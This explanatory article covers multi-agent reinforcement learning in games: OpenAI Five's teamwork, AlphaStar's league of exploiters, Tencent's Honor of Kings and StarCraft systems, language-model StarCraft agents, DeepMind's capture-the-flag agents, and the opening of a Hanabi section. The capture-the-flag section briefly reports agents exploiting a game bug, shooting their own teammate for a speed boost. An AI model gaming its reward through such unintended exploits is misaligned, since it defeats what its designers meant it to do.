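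Greg Brockman, one of OpenAI's founders, told MIT Technology Review's *A team of AI algorithms just crushed humans* (2018) that "coordination and collaboration can emerge very naturally out of the incentives". A small experiment by Berner and colleagues supports this claim. They rewarded agents only for winning or losing, so all five teammates received the same reward whatever the value of τ. The agents learned much more slowly but reached a rating of 155, compared with about 100 for a hand-written program. They played the early game less effectively, but researchers who watched them judged that they had learned to coordinate fights late in the game. Some teamwork can therefore arise without shaped rewards or a gradual change in team spirit, though shared vision and identical networks also helped a good deal.

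### The match against OG

On 13 April 2019 in San Francisco, OpenAI Five beat the professional team OG two games to none in a version of Dota 2 restricted to 17 heroes. OG had won the 2018 world championship but was about 11th in one ranking by the time of the match (Irpan, 2019). The agents had by then played the equivalent of 45,000 years of Dota 2 against themselves, according to OpenAI (2019).

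The first game lasted 38 minutes and was close for the first half. About five minutes in, OG killed several of the agents' heroes in quick succession, and after 18 minutes OG led by 19 kills to 16, according to The Register. Around then, OpenAI Five killed three of OG's heroes in a row, gathered all its heroes in the middle lane and advanced. The network's estimate of its chance of winning rose to 95%. The second game lasted 21 minutes. Johan Sundstein of OG, who plays as N0tail, said after the match that his team "had to split them up and exploit their flaws".

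His remark fits what other players said about the agents' preference for fighting as a group. Berner and colleagues consider the style of play hard to analyse rigorously, and their description of it broadly follows human players' comments. Early in training, the agents sought large group fights instead of building up resources. They either won in under 20 minutes or fell behind and lost slowly. Later, they still relied on group fights when ahead, but when behind they avoided them and collected gold. They also moved heroes back and forth across the map much more often than human teams, which usually give each hero an area and seldom change it.

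The agents also came to concentrate resources on their strongest heroes, as human teams do. A rising τ may have encouraged this, because a hero that keeps most of its own reward has little reason to leave gold to another. But τ cannot be the whole explanation, because with full sharing, 100 gold brings the same immediate reward whoever collects it. Favouring strong heroes then increases the team's reward only through the towers and victories they go on to win, and the lengthening horizon gave these later rewards more weight. The June 2018 version had instead given plenty of early gold to support heroes, which usually get little.

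Some of the best-known comments on the agents' teamwork concern earlier versions. In June 2018 the commentator Blitz compared them to "five selfless players that know a good general strategy". After a match that August, reported in PC Gamer's *How the OpenAI Five tore apart a team of Dota 2 pros*, the former professional Fogged was struck by how they attacked without hesitation. He said many teams first stop to wonder whether they are the stronger side. Five copies that make nearly the same assessment at the same moment don't need to stop. But fast, precise individual play can also look like good teamwork to opponents, and these comments aren't enough to distinguish the two.

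### Looking for plans in the network's memory

Raiman, Zhang and Wolski (2019), in *Long-Term Planning and Situational Awareness in OpenAI Five*, looked for evidence of planning in the network's recurrent layer. They trained small additional networks to use the layer's contents to predict events, such as whether a hero would soon help destroy a particular building. In 1,000 self-play games, the predictions improved as the agents gained experience, and the researchers found signs of plans 30 to 90 seconds ahead.

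They then followed the predictions through the games against OG. In the first game, the small networks predicted an attack on the towers in the middle of the map, and 55 seconds later the team was about to carry it out. By then the predictions included towers inside OG's base, which the team attacked 29 seconds later. In the second game, the networks stopped predicting an attack on one tower when an enemy hero came to defend it.

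Each hero has its own predictions, so comparing them also gives evidence about coordination. Berner and colleagues found that all five heroes' predictions were sometimes for the same building, and all five then joined the attack. In a few other cases, one or two heroes' predictions did not include the building, and the recording showed those heroes busy elsewhere. The copies' memories therefore contained information about who would take part, as well as what the team would do.

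It is less certain whether this amounts to planning. Raiman and colleagues could also predict when the enemy would destroy one of the team's own buildings, which the team certainly did not plan, so the memory can contain a good forecast without containing an intention. An experienced spectator can often tell where a team is heading, and a small network given only the visible state of the game might have predicted as well. Without that comparison, the results show that the memory holds information about future teamwork, but not that this information guides the teamwork. A more direct test would be to alter the memory and see whether the heroes change their target.

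### Teamwork in Honor of Kings

Later work on Honor of Kings, a mobile game published by Tencent, shows which parts of OpenAI's method other researchers kept. Like Dota 2, the game has two teams of five heroes. According to *A Comprehensive Review of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Video Games* (2025), it is simpler than Dota 2, with a smaller map and usually shorter games.

Before the OG match, Zhang, Li and colleagues had trained agents to play a MOBA game in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Multi-agent MOBA Game* (2019). The agents learned overall strategy by imitation and the control of heroes by reinforcement learning, with frequent rewards for cooperation. They always beat the game's bronze-level computer players, who are much weaker than professionals. OpenAI had also expected to need such a hierarchy for Dota 2, but found that more training was enough.

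Tencent's system, described in *Towards Playing Full MOBA Games with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020), kept the single network for all heroes and added a centralised critic. The main change was in how heroes learned to play together. A pool of 40 heroes allows about 214 billion possible pairs of teams. Tencent first divided the heroes into four groups of ten and trained a separate network for each group on one fixed five-against-five line-up. A larger network learned to reproduce the decisions of all four networks, then trained on random line-ups.

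The whole process took 336 hours. When Tencent used random line-ups from the start, as OpenAI had done, the agents were still 400 Elo points short of the target after 480 hours. Training with familiar partners first seems to help, even if the aim is to play with any combination of heroes. The finished system won 40 of 42 matches against professional teams.

Tencent's published rewards include 1 point for a kill and 1 for an assist, so a hero benefits directly from helping a teammate. The paper describes no equivalent of team spirit. Strong teamwork in this kind of game may therefore not require a gradual move to shared rewards, although the two systems differ in too many other ways to show which approach works better.

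Human teams commonly open with particular types of hero in each of the three lanes, but Tencent's agents seldom did. A professional coach called their allocation of resources "a bit weird but effective", and said his players gained slightly more gold and experience in some phases after trying parts of it. Fixed lanes may suit people partly because they leave less to coordinate, and coordination is less of a concern for five copies of the same network.

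## Why did AlphaStar need a league of opponents?

OpenAI Five played a fifth of its training games against older versions of itself so that it would not forget how to beat them. DeepMind went much further for StarCraft II, training twelve agents at once, nine of them only to find weaknesses in the others. It did this because many StarCraft II strategies beat one another in a circle, as in rock-paper-scissors.

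### Strategies that beat one another in a circle

In a non-transitive game, strategy A can beat B and B can beat C, but C can still beat A. Rock-paper-scissors is the simplest example. StarCraft II is similar because each type of unit is strong against some types and weak against others. DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019), the post announcing the final results, illustrates this with three units from the game.

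Plain self-play trains each new version of an agent to beat the previous one. If the first version plays rock, the second learns paper, the third learns scissors, and the fourth plays rock again. Each new version beats the one before it, so training seems to go well, but the fourth version is no better than the first.

Fictitious play, a method that G. W. Brown published in 1951, chooses the best response to the average of all past play. Suppose the record so far contains R rocks, P papers and S scissors. Counting a win as +1 and a loss as −1, each move would have scored the following total against that record:

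rock: S − P  paper: R − S  scissors: P − R

After one rock, paper scores best. After one rock and one paper, paper still scores best, with 1 against 0 for scissors. After one rock and two papers, paper and scissors tie at 1. If the learner changes its move whenever there is a tie, it now plays scissors three times, rock three times, paper three times, and so on in that order. After 303 rounds it has played 100 rocks, 101 papers and 102 scissors. Its mix of moves approaches one third of each, the Nash equilibrium of the game, and no opponent can expect to win against that mix.

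However, the learner's latest move still cycles. Only the average of its moves converges, so the guarantee applies to a random mixture of all past versions, and the newest version may be easy to beat.

Fictitious self-play applies this idea to learning agents by drawing their opponents evenly from all of their past versions. In two-player zero-sum games, the mixture of versions converges to a Nash equilibrium if each new version is a best response to the earlier ones. A neural network trained for a limited time only approximates a best response, and DeepMind found that fictitious self-play did not produce strong StarCraft agents.

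### Choosing which past opponents to play

Choosing past opponents with equal probability wastes games, as Vinyals and colleagues point out, because an agent soon beats many of them almost every time. It also neglects strategies that are rare but strong. If an agent beats 99 of its past opponents and always loses to the hundredth, it plays the one it needs to practice against in only 1% of its games.

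DeepMind's remedy was prioritised fictitious self-play. If *w*_B is the learning agent's win rate against past opponent B, then

probability of choosing B = f(*w*_B) / (f(*w*₁) + f(*w*₂) + … + f(*w*ₙ)),

where the sum covers all *n* candidates and f is a weighting function. The usual choice is

f_hard(*w*) = (1 − *w*)^*p*,

which favours the opponents that beat the agent most often, and more strongly so the larger *p* is. The alternative,

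f_var(*w*) = *w*(1 − *w*),

favours opponents of about the agent's own strength. For three past opponents and *p* = 2, the probabilities are:

| Past opponent | Agent's win rate | Even draw | f_hard | f_var |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 90% | 33% | 1% | 18% |
| Y | 60% | 33% | 20% | 49% |
| Z | 20% | 33% | 79% | 33% |

With f_hard, the agent plays most of its games against Z and never plays opponents it always beats. This brings it close to maximising its worst result instead of its average. But an agent that mostly faces its hardest opponents may lose nearly every game and learn little, so DeepMind used f_var for struggling main agents and for some of the exploiters' games.

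### Main agents and exploiters

A StarCraft II player commands one of three races, Terran, Protoss or Zerg, each with its own units and buildings. For each race, DeepMind trained one main agent, one main exploiter and two league exploiters. From time to time, DeepMind added a frozen copy of each agent to the league as a permanent opponent, and by the end the league had almost 900 players.

| Type of agent | Number | Opponents | When a copy joins the league | Return to the starting network |
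|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main agent | 3 | 35% current main agents; 50% all past players; 15% past main agents it can no longer beat and past main exploiters | Every 2 billion steps | Never |
| Main exploiter | 3 | Current main agents, or their past versions in half its games if it wins under 20% | After beating all three main agents in over 70% of games, or after 4 billion steps | Each time |
| League exploiter | 6 | All past players | After beating every player in the league in over 70% of games, or after 2 billion steps | 25% of the time |

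At the training speed of about 50,000 steps a second, 2 billion steps took some 11 hours.

DeepMind intended only the main agents to play people. A main exploiter only has to beat the main agents, so it can specialise in a single surprise attack that other opponents would stop easily. A frozen copy of it then joins the league, where the prioritised draw keeps selecting it as an opponent until the main agents can beat it. The exploiter starts again from a network trained to imitate people, which makes it more likely to find a different weakness. League exploiters look for strategies that no player in the league can beat.

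Vinyals and colleagues counted about 3 million cycles in the league, meaning trios in which each player beat the next at least 70% of the time. These made up roughly one in 40 of all possible trios. Only about 200 of them consisted entirely of main agents. If a third of the players were main agents, as the schedule for saving copies implies, trios with an exploiter were only about 30 times as common as trios without one. That ratio is far too small to explain the difference. The main agents therefore improved fairly steadily, while the exploiters around them beat one another in cycles.

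DeepMind also calculated which mixture of the saved players was hardest to exploit at each stage of training. The mixture consisted mostly of recent players. This matters because a single agent plays each match, but the theory of fictitious play gives a guarantee only for a mixture.

### What human games added

Exploiters can only challenge a main agent with strategies they have found themselves. StarCraft II offers about 10²⁶ possible actions at each step, and an agent takes thousands of actions before it learns whether it has won. For example, if an agent that fights well with ground units tries flying units, it will use them badly at first and lose more often, so training discourages the attempt. It would have to carry out a long and exact series of steps by chance to discover that flying units are worth having.

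DeepMind therefore began with imitation. It trained a network to predict the next action in 971,000 recorded games by players from the top 22%, then trained it further on 16,000 wins by much stronger players. All twelve agents started from networks trained this way.

Imitation at the start was not enough, because reinforcement learning tends to drop any strategy that is hard to improve. Throughout training, DeepMind therefore penalized agents more the further their action probabilities moved from those of the imitation network. In some games, it also gave the main agents a strategy taken from a human game and rewarded them for following it. The strategy consisted of the first 20 buildings and units in order, and a list of what the player had made by the end. For the opening, the reward depended on the edit distance, which is the number of additions, removals and replacements needed to turn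 the agent's list into the player's. In the games against people, the main agents chose their own strategies.

Human games also supplied much of the league's variety, because exploiters restarted from the imitation network. DeepMind believed that even a full league would have had almost no chance of developing successful StarCraft strategies without prior knowledge, whereas in hide-and-seek, competition was enough for agents to discover forts and ramps from random movement.

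### The results of October 2019

DeepMind entered AlphaStar on Battle.net under anonymous accounts, with limits on how fast it could act. The final agents reached Grandmaster, the highest league, with all three races. Their ratings on Blizzard's scale, which resembles Elo, were 6,275 for Protoss, 6,048 for Terran and 5,835 for Zerg, above 99.8% of ranked players on the European server. The networks trained only by imitation had averaged 3,699, above 84% of players. Reinforcement learning in the league accounts for the rest of the gain, but these ratings do not show how much of it came from the exploiters.

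Vinyals and colleagues trained smaller versions of AlphaStar, changing one part at a time. They rated the resulting main agents on a different Elo scale from the full league's, with 0 set as the rating of a player that never acts. To measure forgetting, they took an agent's lowest win rate against any of its past versions, averaged over training.

| Training opponents | Elo | Win rate against the most difficult past version |
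|---|---|---|
| Fictitious self-play | 1,143 | 69% |
| Prioritised fictitious self-play | 1,273 | 70% |
| Plain self-play | 1,519 | 46% |
| Half plain self-play, half prioritised | 1,540 | 71% |
| The same, with main exploiters | 1,693 | not given |
| The same, with both kinds of exploiter | 1,824 | not given |

Plain self-play produced strong agents, only 21 points below the half-and-half method, but they lost more than half their games against some earlier version of themselves. Agents trained by fictitious self-play still did well against earlier versions but improved slowly, probably because they spent so many games on opponents they had long outgrown. The half-and-half method avoided both problems, and adding the exploiters then gained 284 points. A 284-point lead means winning 84% of games by the chess formula, but 67% by the version Vinyals and colleagues give, which uses e in place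 of 10.

Without any human data, the agent's rating was only 149, below the 418 of StarCraft's built-in "Very Easy" player. Imitation alone reached 936, and reinforcement learning from that starting point added only 84 points. Adding a penalty for leaving human-like play raised the rating to 1,400, and adding human build orders raised it to 1,540. Keeping the agent close to human play during training therefore raised the rating far more than reinforcement learning did without it.

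All these comparisons used one map and one match-up, Protoss against Protoss, and ran for about a twentieth as many steps as the full training run. The human-data tests also left out the exploiters, so they can't show how far a full league would have made up for the missing human games. The opponents used for the ratings included 20 league exploiters from the full run, so an agent that had trained against exploiters had in effect practised for the test.

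### Competition as a training method

DeepMind compares the exploiters to friends who help a StarCraft player practise by exposing flaws in that player's game. The comparison fits the exploiters' effect on the main agent, but not their incentives. An exploiter is rewarded for winning, which becomes harder when the main agent learns to stop its attack. Exploiters help the main agent because of how DeepMind chooses which agents play each other and when an exploiter starts again.

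AlphaStar is therefore evidence that well-arranged competition can make an agent hard to beat, but it isn't evidence of cooperation, because the two players in a match have opposed interests and a single network controls each army. The league would also need changes to work for a cooperative game. A main agent can prepare for any opponent by practising against the most damaging ones, since every opponent is playing to beat it. In a cooperative game, the equivalent of an exploiter would be a partner that sabotages the agent, and practising with saboteurs is poor preparation for a partner who is trying to succeed but has different habits.

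The main exploiters' results got worse as league training went on. Vinyals and colleagues took this as a sign that the main agents had fewer weaknesses left, but the results would also have got worse if the weaknesses remained but had become too hard for the exploiters to find.

### Did the exploiters find the weaknesses?

In *A Robust and Opponent-Aware League Training Method for StarCraft II* (2023), Huang, Wu and colleagues rebuilt AlphaStar's league at Tencent and found that its exploiters gradually lost the ability to beat the main agent. They suggest that an exploiter searching freely among all strategies is too unlikely to find one that beats a strong opponent.

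In the ROA-Star system, some exploiters therefore follow one human build order until their next reset. One type starts from the latest main agent and practises a build order that often wins for that agent, so it can find mistakes in how the agent handles its units. Another type starts from the imitation network and practises a build order that the main agent carries out badly, which exposes strategies the main agent has neglected.

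Huang and colleagues trained both systems for ten days with equal computing power and tested the main agents against all the saved players from both leagues. The rebuilt AlphaStar won 70% of its games on average but only 1% against its most difficult opponent. For ROA-Star, the figures were 84% and 44%. The rebuilt AlphaStar had at least one serious weakness that training against its own exploiters had not fixed, and this weakness was not visible in its average win rate. The test does not measure the original AlphaStar, which trained for much longer and on far more hardware. ROA-Star's agents also had help in predicting the opponent's strategy and a reward for scouting, so its better results can't be attributed to its exploiters alone.

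The original AlphaStar had weaknesses too. Huang and colleagues report that in the published Battle.net games, some Grandmaster players beat it easily with uncommon strategies such as the cannon rush, an early attack with armed buildings placed near the opponent's base. DeepMind had included a cannon rush among the 17 strategies it used to check robustness, but learning agents played those strategies, and a person may carry out the same plan quite differently.

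A league also needs strong exploiters from early on, which is hard at a smaller scale. Han, Xiong and colleagues (2020) trained a Zerg agent, *TStarBot-X*, with a small league modelled on AlphaStar's. Its learners processed about a thirtieth as much data per second as AlphaStar's. In several attempts, the main agent settled within days on one of two early attacks, and the whole league used few types of unit. Exploiters that were reset to the imitation network could not catch up with the main agent in their allotted training time.

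Han and colleagues responded by training six more imitation networks, each on human games that featured a particular unit or strategy, and starting different exploiters from them. They also let an exploiter continue from an earlier one that still won 20–50% of its games against the main agent. In week-long comparisons, these changes barely strengthened the league as a whole but clearly strengthened the main agent, which exploiters are meant to improve. With further additions, including some hand-written rules, the final agent won 35 of 36 games against two Master and two Grandmaster players.

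Han and colleagues also found that AlphaStar's Zerg agent used only four types of unit against other Zerg players in its published games. Training against a varied league evidently does not ensure that an agent will play in varied ways.

*SCC* (2020) reports that another system, StarCraft Commander, used about a tenth of AlphaStar's computing power and beat top professionals at a live event. However, according to Huang and colleagues, it had no limit on how fast it could act. Like AlphaStar, it relied on imitation learning before reinforcement learning.

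More recent tests suggest that league training reduces exploitation but doesn't eliminate it. In *Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a study of training methods for a two-player game, league training helped make policies more robust. But a new exploiter, trained against a frozen league-trained policy until it stopped improving, succeeded 94% of the time. This is a severe test because the frozen policy could not adapt, but an agent released for public use is in the same position if its developers stop training it.

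*Minimax Exploiter* (2023) contrasts league training with DeepNash, an agent for the board game Stratego whose learning rule steers its policy directly towards a Nash equilibrium. An equilibrium strategy protects a player from exploitation but does not take full advantage of an opponent's mistakes. *AlphaExploitem* (2026) therefore trains a poker agent against a small league of strong players, its own past versions and deliberately flawed players, so that it also learns to exploit poor play.

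### StarCraft agents built on language models

Since 2024, researchers have used language models to play StarCraft II. In TextStarCraft II, a text version of the game, the model makes the strategic decisions but does not control individual units. The original tests used the game's ten built-in difficulty levels. Level 7, "Elite", is the highest at which the built-in opponent does not cheat. *Society of Mind Meets Real-Time Strategy* (2025) reports that most of the models in those tests could beat level 5.

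Speed is an obvious problem for a model that has to write out its decisions, so *Orak* (2025), a collection of game tests for language models, pauses StarCraft while the model works. Other researchers have tried to improve the decisions. In *World Models for Policy Refinement in StarCraft II*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to predict what a player would see shortly after an action, so that an agent could revise its plan before acting. *LLMs Are Not Good Strategists, Yet Memory-Enhanced Agency Boosts Reasoning* (2026) argues that earlier language-model agents lacked an organised way to learn from their own games.

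In September 2026, *JEV-Star* reported that an agent with OpenAI's GPT-6 as its planner had won all four of its completed games against non-cheating levels of the game's built-in player, two of them at level 7. It lost at level 8, where the built-in player has extra vision. Before any league training, AlphaStar's imitation network for Protoss won 87% of its games against the built-in Elite player, and 96% after training on the strongest players' wins. AlphaStar was therefore roughly as strong at the start of its league as JEV-Star is now, although the game versions and conditions differ.

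Language models have gone further by writing programs that play without them. In *Compiled Agency*, Huang and Xiao (2026) gave coding agents a description of StarCraft II, access to the game and an empty file. The agents ran their own experiments and were not told of any limit on time or cost. Huang and Xiao then tested each finished program in 16 games on new maps and starting conditions. At level 10, where the built-in player cheats most, three programs by OpenAI's GPT-6-astra won 16, 5 and 12 games. Programs by Anthropic's Fable 5 won 59% of their games at the Elite level but none at level 10.

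Like AlphaStar, these programs depended on the opponents they were developed against. GPT-6-astra's best level-10 program won 59 of 60 games across all ten levels, while the programs it developed against the Elite player won at most one game in six at level 10. The built-in players do not adapt to their opponent, so they do not search for its weaknesses as an exploiter would. A learning agent trained against one of the frozen programs would be a harder test than level 10.

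## What did capture the flag show about playing with changing teammates?

In capture the flag, DeepMind changed the agents' teammates as well as their opponents from game to game. The aim was ad-hoc team play, which means cooperating with unfamiliar teammates without prior agreement. AlphaStar had trained against hundreds of opponents but never had a teammate, and each hero in OpenAI Five played alongside four copies of its own network. The trained capture the flag agents won games alongside people they had never played with, but it is hard to tell how much of this was due to cooperation rather than individual skill.

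### A game that favours different roles

A player scores by carrying the opponents' flag home, but only if their own flag is at its base. A tagged carrier drops the flag. Players from the team that owns it can then return it to its base by touching it, while players from the other team can pick it up and carry on. When each team holds the other's flag, neither can score until somebody tags a carrier. A team of two can therefore get stuck if both players attack all the time, and it never scores if both stay at home.

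Jaderberg and colleagues gave each agent the picture on its screen and the points it earned on the scoreboard. At each step, the agent picked one of 540 combinations of turning, moving, jumping and tagging. It couldn't send messages to its teammate or see the teammate's screen. Each agent had its own network, which learned from that agent's games. The indoor maps were mazes that changed every game, so teammates couldn't settle on a route or a post in advance.

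### Two levels of training

Agents that received a reward only at the end of the match learned nothing. Quake has a points system that could provide rewards during the match, with 6 points for capturing a flag, 5 when a teammate captures one and 2 for tagging an opponent who is carrying a flag. DeepMind kept the system's 13 events but let each agent have its own values for them.

The inner level of training is ordinary reinforcement learning. It adjusts the agent's policy π to maximise

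J_inner(π) = E[w(ρ₀) + γw(ρ₁) + γ²w(ρ₂) + …],

where ρₜ stands for the game points at step *t*, which show what event has just happened, w is the agent's table of values for the events, and E is the average over maps, teammates and opponents. Winning the match is not one of the 13 events, so the inner level never rewards it directly. The outer level adjusts w, together with training settings φ such as the learning rate, to maximise

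J_outer(w, φ) = P(the agent's team wins).

The program uses population-based training, a form of selection among the 30 agents. From time to time, it compares two agents, using their Elo ratings to estimate how often two copies of the first would beat two copies of the second. If the estimate is below a set threshold, the first agent copies the second's network, event values and settings. Each inherited value then has a 5% chance of changing by 20% up or down, and the agent plays 1,000 games before it can change again.

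An agent's values might lead it to chase opponents for tags while they carry off its flag. It could then collect plenty of internal reward and still lose. Its rating would fall, and it would probably eventually inherit the values of an agent that wins more. Changing the teams makes this selection fairer. If two agents always played together, no one could tell from their results which of them deserved the credit, but an agent that keeps winning with different teammates is probably contributing to the wins.

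Early in training, agents put a high value on picking up the opponents' flag. Later they valued this less, and the reward for tagging an opponent and the penalty for letting the opponents score both doubled.

The designers chose the 13 events and decided which were good and which were bad, leaving only the sizes of the starting values to chance. Because the values changed by 20% at a time, they could shrink but not change sign. Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2019) understate this guidance in *Capture the Flag*, DeepMind's account of the results published in *Science*, when they write that the agents learn everything from one signal per match, whether their team won. The good events included a teammate's capturing, picking up or returning a flag, so every agent benefited from its teammate's success from the first game. Selection could raise or lower the degree of sharing, whereas OpenAI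 set it by hand in Dota 2.

### Varied teammates of similar skill

To set up a training game, the program picks one agent at random and then three more, favouring agents of about the same skill. If P is the first agent's estimated chance of beating a candidate, the candidate's weight in the draw is

exp(−(P − 0.5)² / 2σ²), with σ = 1/6.

A candidate as strong as the first agent has a weight of 1. The weight falls to 0.14 for a candidate the first agent would beat five times in six, and to 0.01 for one it would always beat. The program then splits the four players into two teams at random.

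Opponents of similar skill serve the same purpose here as in self-play, but with changing teammates, an agent has to respond to what its teammate is doing or play in a way that works with almost anyone. Two agents that always play together can rely on habits that nobody else shares, such as one always attacking and the other always defending. An agent with 29 possible teammates can't rely on such habits because it doesn't know which job its teammate will take.

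However, the teammates were less varied than the size of the population suggests. IEEE Spectrum explained that each agent develops its own policy and can specialise a little, but weaker agents copy stronger ones, which limits how much they differ. An agent never shared a game with itself, but it could meet a recent copy of itself. Jaderberg and colleagues list the difficulty of keeping a population diverse as one limitation of their method.

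Skill also varied little within a game. Wojciech Czarnecki of DeepMind said in The New York Times' *DeepMind Can Now Beat Us at Multiplayer Games, Too* (2019) that the agents "can adapt to teammates with arbitrary skills", but the matchmaking gave them little practice at it. *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data* describes a method that deliberately provides this practice. It trains an agent to play a cooperative cooking game with partners from separate training runs, which have different habits, and with earlier, less skilled versions of those partners.

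McKee, Leibo and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying the effects of environment and population diversity in multi-agent reinforcement learning*, measured what a larger population adds. They built a simpler capture-the-flag game on a grid, trained populations of different sizes on a single map, and had the populations play one another:

| Agents in the population | Elo |
|---|---|
| 1 | 751 |
| 2 | 936 |
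| 4 | 1,042 |
| 8 | 1,123 |
| 16 | 1,145 |

By the Elo formula, a team from the largest population would beat a team of copies of a single agent about 91% of the time. Nearly half of the rating gain came from adding a second agent to the population. But both members of a team always came from the same population, so these ratings measure team strength, not how well agents play with unfamiliar teammates.

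A cooking game in the same study is more relevant because McKee and colleagues paired agents from different populations. Agents from larger populations again scored higher. Population size made no difference in the other two games, which involved avoiding collisions in traffic and harvesting apples without using them up. Variety among partners evidently helps in only some games.

Varied maps also had a large effect. In the grid version of capture the flag, agents trained on one map had a rating of 258 on unseen maps, compared with 1,369 for agents trained on 10,000 maps. DeepMind's original agents trained with both kinds of variety, so we can't credit their success with new teammates on new maps to the changing teammates alone.

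### The tournament with people

Jaderberg and colleagues invited 40 people with experience of first-person games. Each person played two games against Quake's scripted players, then seven games with a random mix of people and agents as teammates and opponents. The participants didn't know which players were agents and couldn't talk to one another. The maps were new to everyone.

Teams of two agents captured an average of 16 more flags per game than teams of two people. People beat a team of two agents only when they had an agent as a teammate, and then in just 5% of games.

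Jaderberg and colleagues take this last result as a sign that the agents can cooperate with unfamiliar teammates. It is weak evidence, because individual skill would explain it just as well, with no bonus for working well together. Two equally good pairs of agents should each win half their games, which is odds of 1 to 1. Replacing one agent with a person lowers the chance of winning to 5%, or odds of 1 to 19. If a player contributes the same amount to every team, as the team Elo ratings assume, replacing the second agent as well would multiply the odds by 1/19 again, making them 1 to 361. Two people would then be expected to win no games in a small tournament, and they won none.

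The results are also consistent with the agents not playing much worse when their teammates were unfamiliar. This matters because Hanabi agents often do very badly with partners they did not train with. A test of whether the agents actively helped their human teammates could compare how the same person does with an agent and with an equally skilled human, against the same opponents.

DeepMind also surveyed the participants about their teammates, and Jaderberg and colleagues report that people rated the agents as more collaborative than the human players. The participants did not know which players were agents, which makes the survey more credible. But DeepMind's account includes neither the questions nor the scores, and people may well call a teammate collaborative simply because it captures many flags. Even agents that DeepMind had slowed to human reaction times captured, picked up and returned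 more flags than the people did.

### What the network knew about its teammate

To study what the agents had learned, Jaderberg and colleagues wrote 40 yes-or-no questions about the game, such as whether the agent had the flag or had recently seen its teammate. They asked each question about five moments, from 20 frames in the past to 20 frames in the future, which made 200 questions in total. For each one, they trained a simple classifier to predict the answer from the agent's internal state.

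The classifiers did well on many of these facts. For example, they scored 91% at telling whether both flags were lying loose on the map, where guessing gives 50%. They scored 70% for an agent trained by self-play. They could read facts about the agent's own base first, then facts about the opponents' base and picking up the flag, and later facts about the teammate.

One neuron was active only when the teammate was holding the flag. After 45,000 games this information was spread across the network, but by about 200,000 games it could be read from that single neuron. An agent could use it to decide whether to protect its teammate or wait for the next flag. However, the game shows the status of the flags on the screen, so the agent may only have needed to read it there. As with OpenAI Five's memory, it is also unclear whether the information affects the agent's choices. Forcing the neuron on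 or off during a game would test this.

### Coordination or good individual play?

Jaderberg and colleagues also looked for patterns in the agents' behaviour by cutting recorded games into two-second clips and using a program to sort them into 32 groups. Several of these groups correspond to tactics that people use. Defending the home base became more common late in training, as the penalty for letting the opponents score grew. Following a teammate became very common midway through training and then almost disappeared.

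DeepMind attributes the decline in following teammates to the agents learning to cooperate "in a more complementary manner". Two players in the same place often duplicate each other's work, so following less could reflect a better division of labour. The decline also fits a simpler explanation, that the agents got better at navigating and no longer needed to follow a teammate to find a flag. By the end of training, the agents mostly used their memory to recall the entrances to the two bases, which would help them find the way alone.

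The best-known example of teamwork is "base camping", in which an agent waits in the opponents' base for the flag to reappear. Mark Riedl, an AI researcher at Georgia Tech, told The New York Times that the agents were not really collaborating, because they only responded to events in the game and did not exchange messages. Max Jaderberg did not want to define teamwork, but replied that base camping "is only possible if it is relying on its teammates".

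Riedl's standard seems too strict, since two people can carry a sofa downstairs together without speaking. Communication does help, though, and two professional testers needed it to be precise for the plan that finally beat the agents on one fixed map. A more useful test is whether one player's choices depend on what the other is doing. Base camping passes this test only in part. The opponents' flag reappears as soon as a teammate has carried it home, so the agent waiting at their base benefits from its teammate's work. But the agent might have learned only that waiting there usually helps, and do so no matter what its teammate is doing.

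Base camping also appeared only in agents with a particular kind of memory. Their network has two recurrent parts, one that updates at every step and a slower one that updates once every several steps. Agents without the slower part did not camp, even though they also trained with changing teammates. The tactic therefore depended on the individual agent's memory as well as on how its teammates were chosen.

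According to the Times, agents also learned to race towards the opponents' base when a teammate was about to score. This related habit is better evidence of coordination because the timing depends on the teammate's progress, although the article gives no figures for how often it happened. Smithsonian magazine's *A.I. Is Learning Teamwork by Dominating in Multiplayer Video Games* mentions a trick that didn't require the teammate's cooperation, in which agents shot their own teammate in the back because a bug turned the hit into a burst of speed.

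Passing is easier to recognise as coordination because a pass is useful only if a teammate receives it. *Emergent Coordination Through Competition* (2019) applied population-based training to simulated soccer for a similar reason, and reports complex coordinated behaviour among players that learned independently.

The closest thing to a separate test of coordination in the capture the flag research is a game that Jaderberg and colleagues call "fetch". Two copies of the same agent collect flags in a new maze with no opponents, so tagging and defence don't matter.

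| Agent | Teammates in training | Reward | Flags per game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | Copies of itself | Quake's points | 9 |
| Population | Changing | Quake's points | 14 |
| Population with learned rewards | Changing | Learned | 23 |
| Full agent, with the slower memory | Changing | Learned | 37 |

Quake's scripted players scored 14. A version of the full agent trained only on fetch scored 44, so the skills from the full game carried over quite well. The first two rows suggest that training with changing teammates helps, but population-based training also tuned the learning settings in the second row, which may account for some of the difference. The slower memory brought the largest gain. Jaderberg and colleagues conclude that the full agent had learned a way of coordinating that the others had not.

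Better navigation would also raise the score, and the table does not separate its effect from that of teamwork. A lone agent's score would help. Suppose it takes a minute to run from one base to the other. A lone player then scores every two minutes. Two players running side by side do no better, because there is only one flag to fetch. But if one waits at the far base while the other carries the flag home, they score every minute. A pair that scored nearly twice as much as a lone agent would be dividing the work well, however fast each could run.

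## Why do Hanabi agents fail with partners they did not train with?

In Hanabi, a skilled player can ruin a game by misreading a partner's hint, whereas a capture-the-flag player who runs fast and tags accurately helps any team. Hanabi agents that averaged over 20 points out of 25 with copies of themselves have scored almost nothing with equally good agents from another training run, because the two had learned different codes for what hints and other actions mean.

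### The rules

The deck has 50 cards in five colours. Each colour has three 1s, two 2s, two 3s, two 4s and one 5. Players hold five cards each, or four in games with four or five players, and see every hand except their own. The team starts with eight hint tokens and three lives.

On each turn a player gives a hint, discards a card or plays one. A hint uses up a token and points out all the cards of one colour or number in one teammate's hand. Discarding a card or completing a stack gives a token back. A played card scores a point if it is the next one its colour needs. Otherwise, the team loses the card and a life. The highest possible score is 25, and a team that loses all three lives gets zero.

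Bard and colleagues calculated that a team can give at most 29 hints in a game: eight from the starting tokens, 17 from discards and four from completed stacks. That isn't enough to tell the players the colour and number of all 25 cards they need to play, so good teams make each hint convey more than its literal content.

### What a hint implies

Bard and colleagues give an example from a four-player game. It is A's turn, and B and C play next. The red stack is empty and the white stack has its 1. B holds the red 1 and a yellow 1, which is useless because the yellow stack already has its 1. A points to B's red 1 and says only that it is red.

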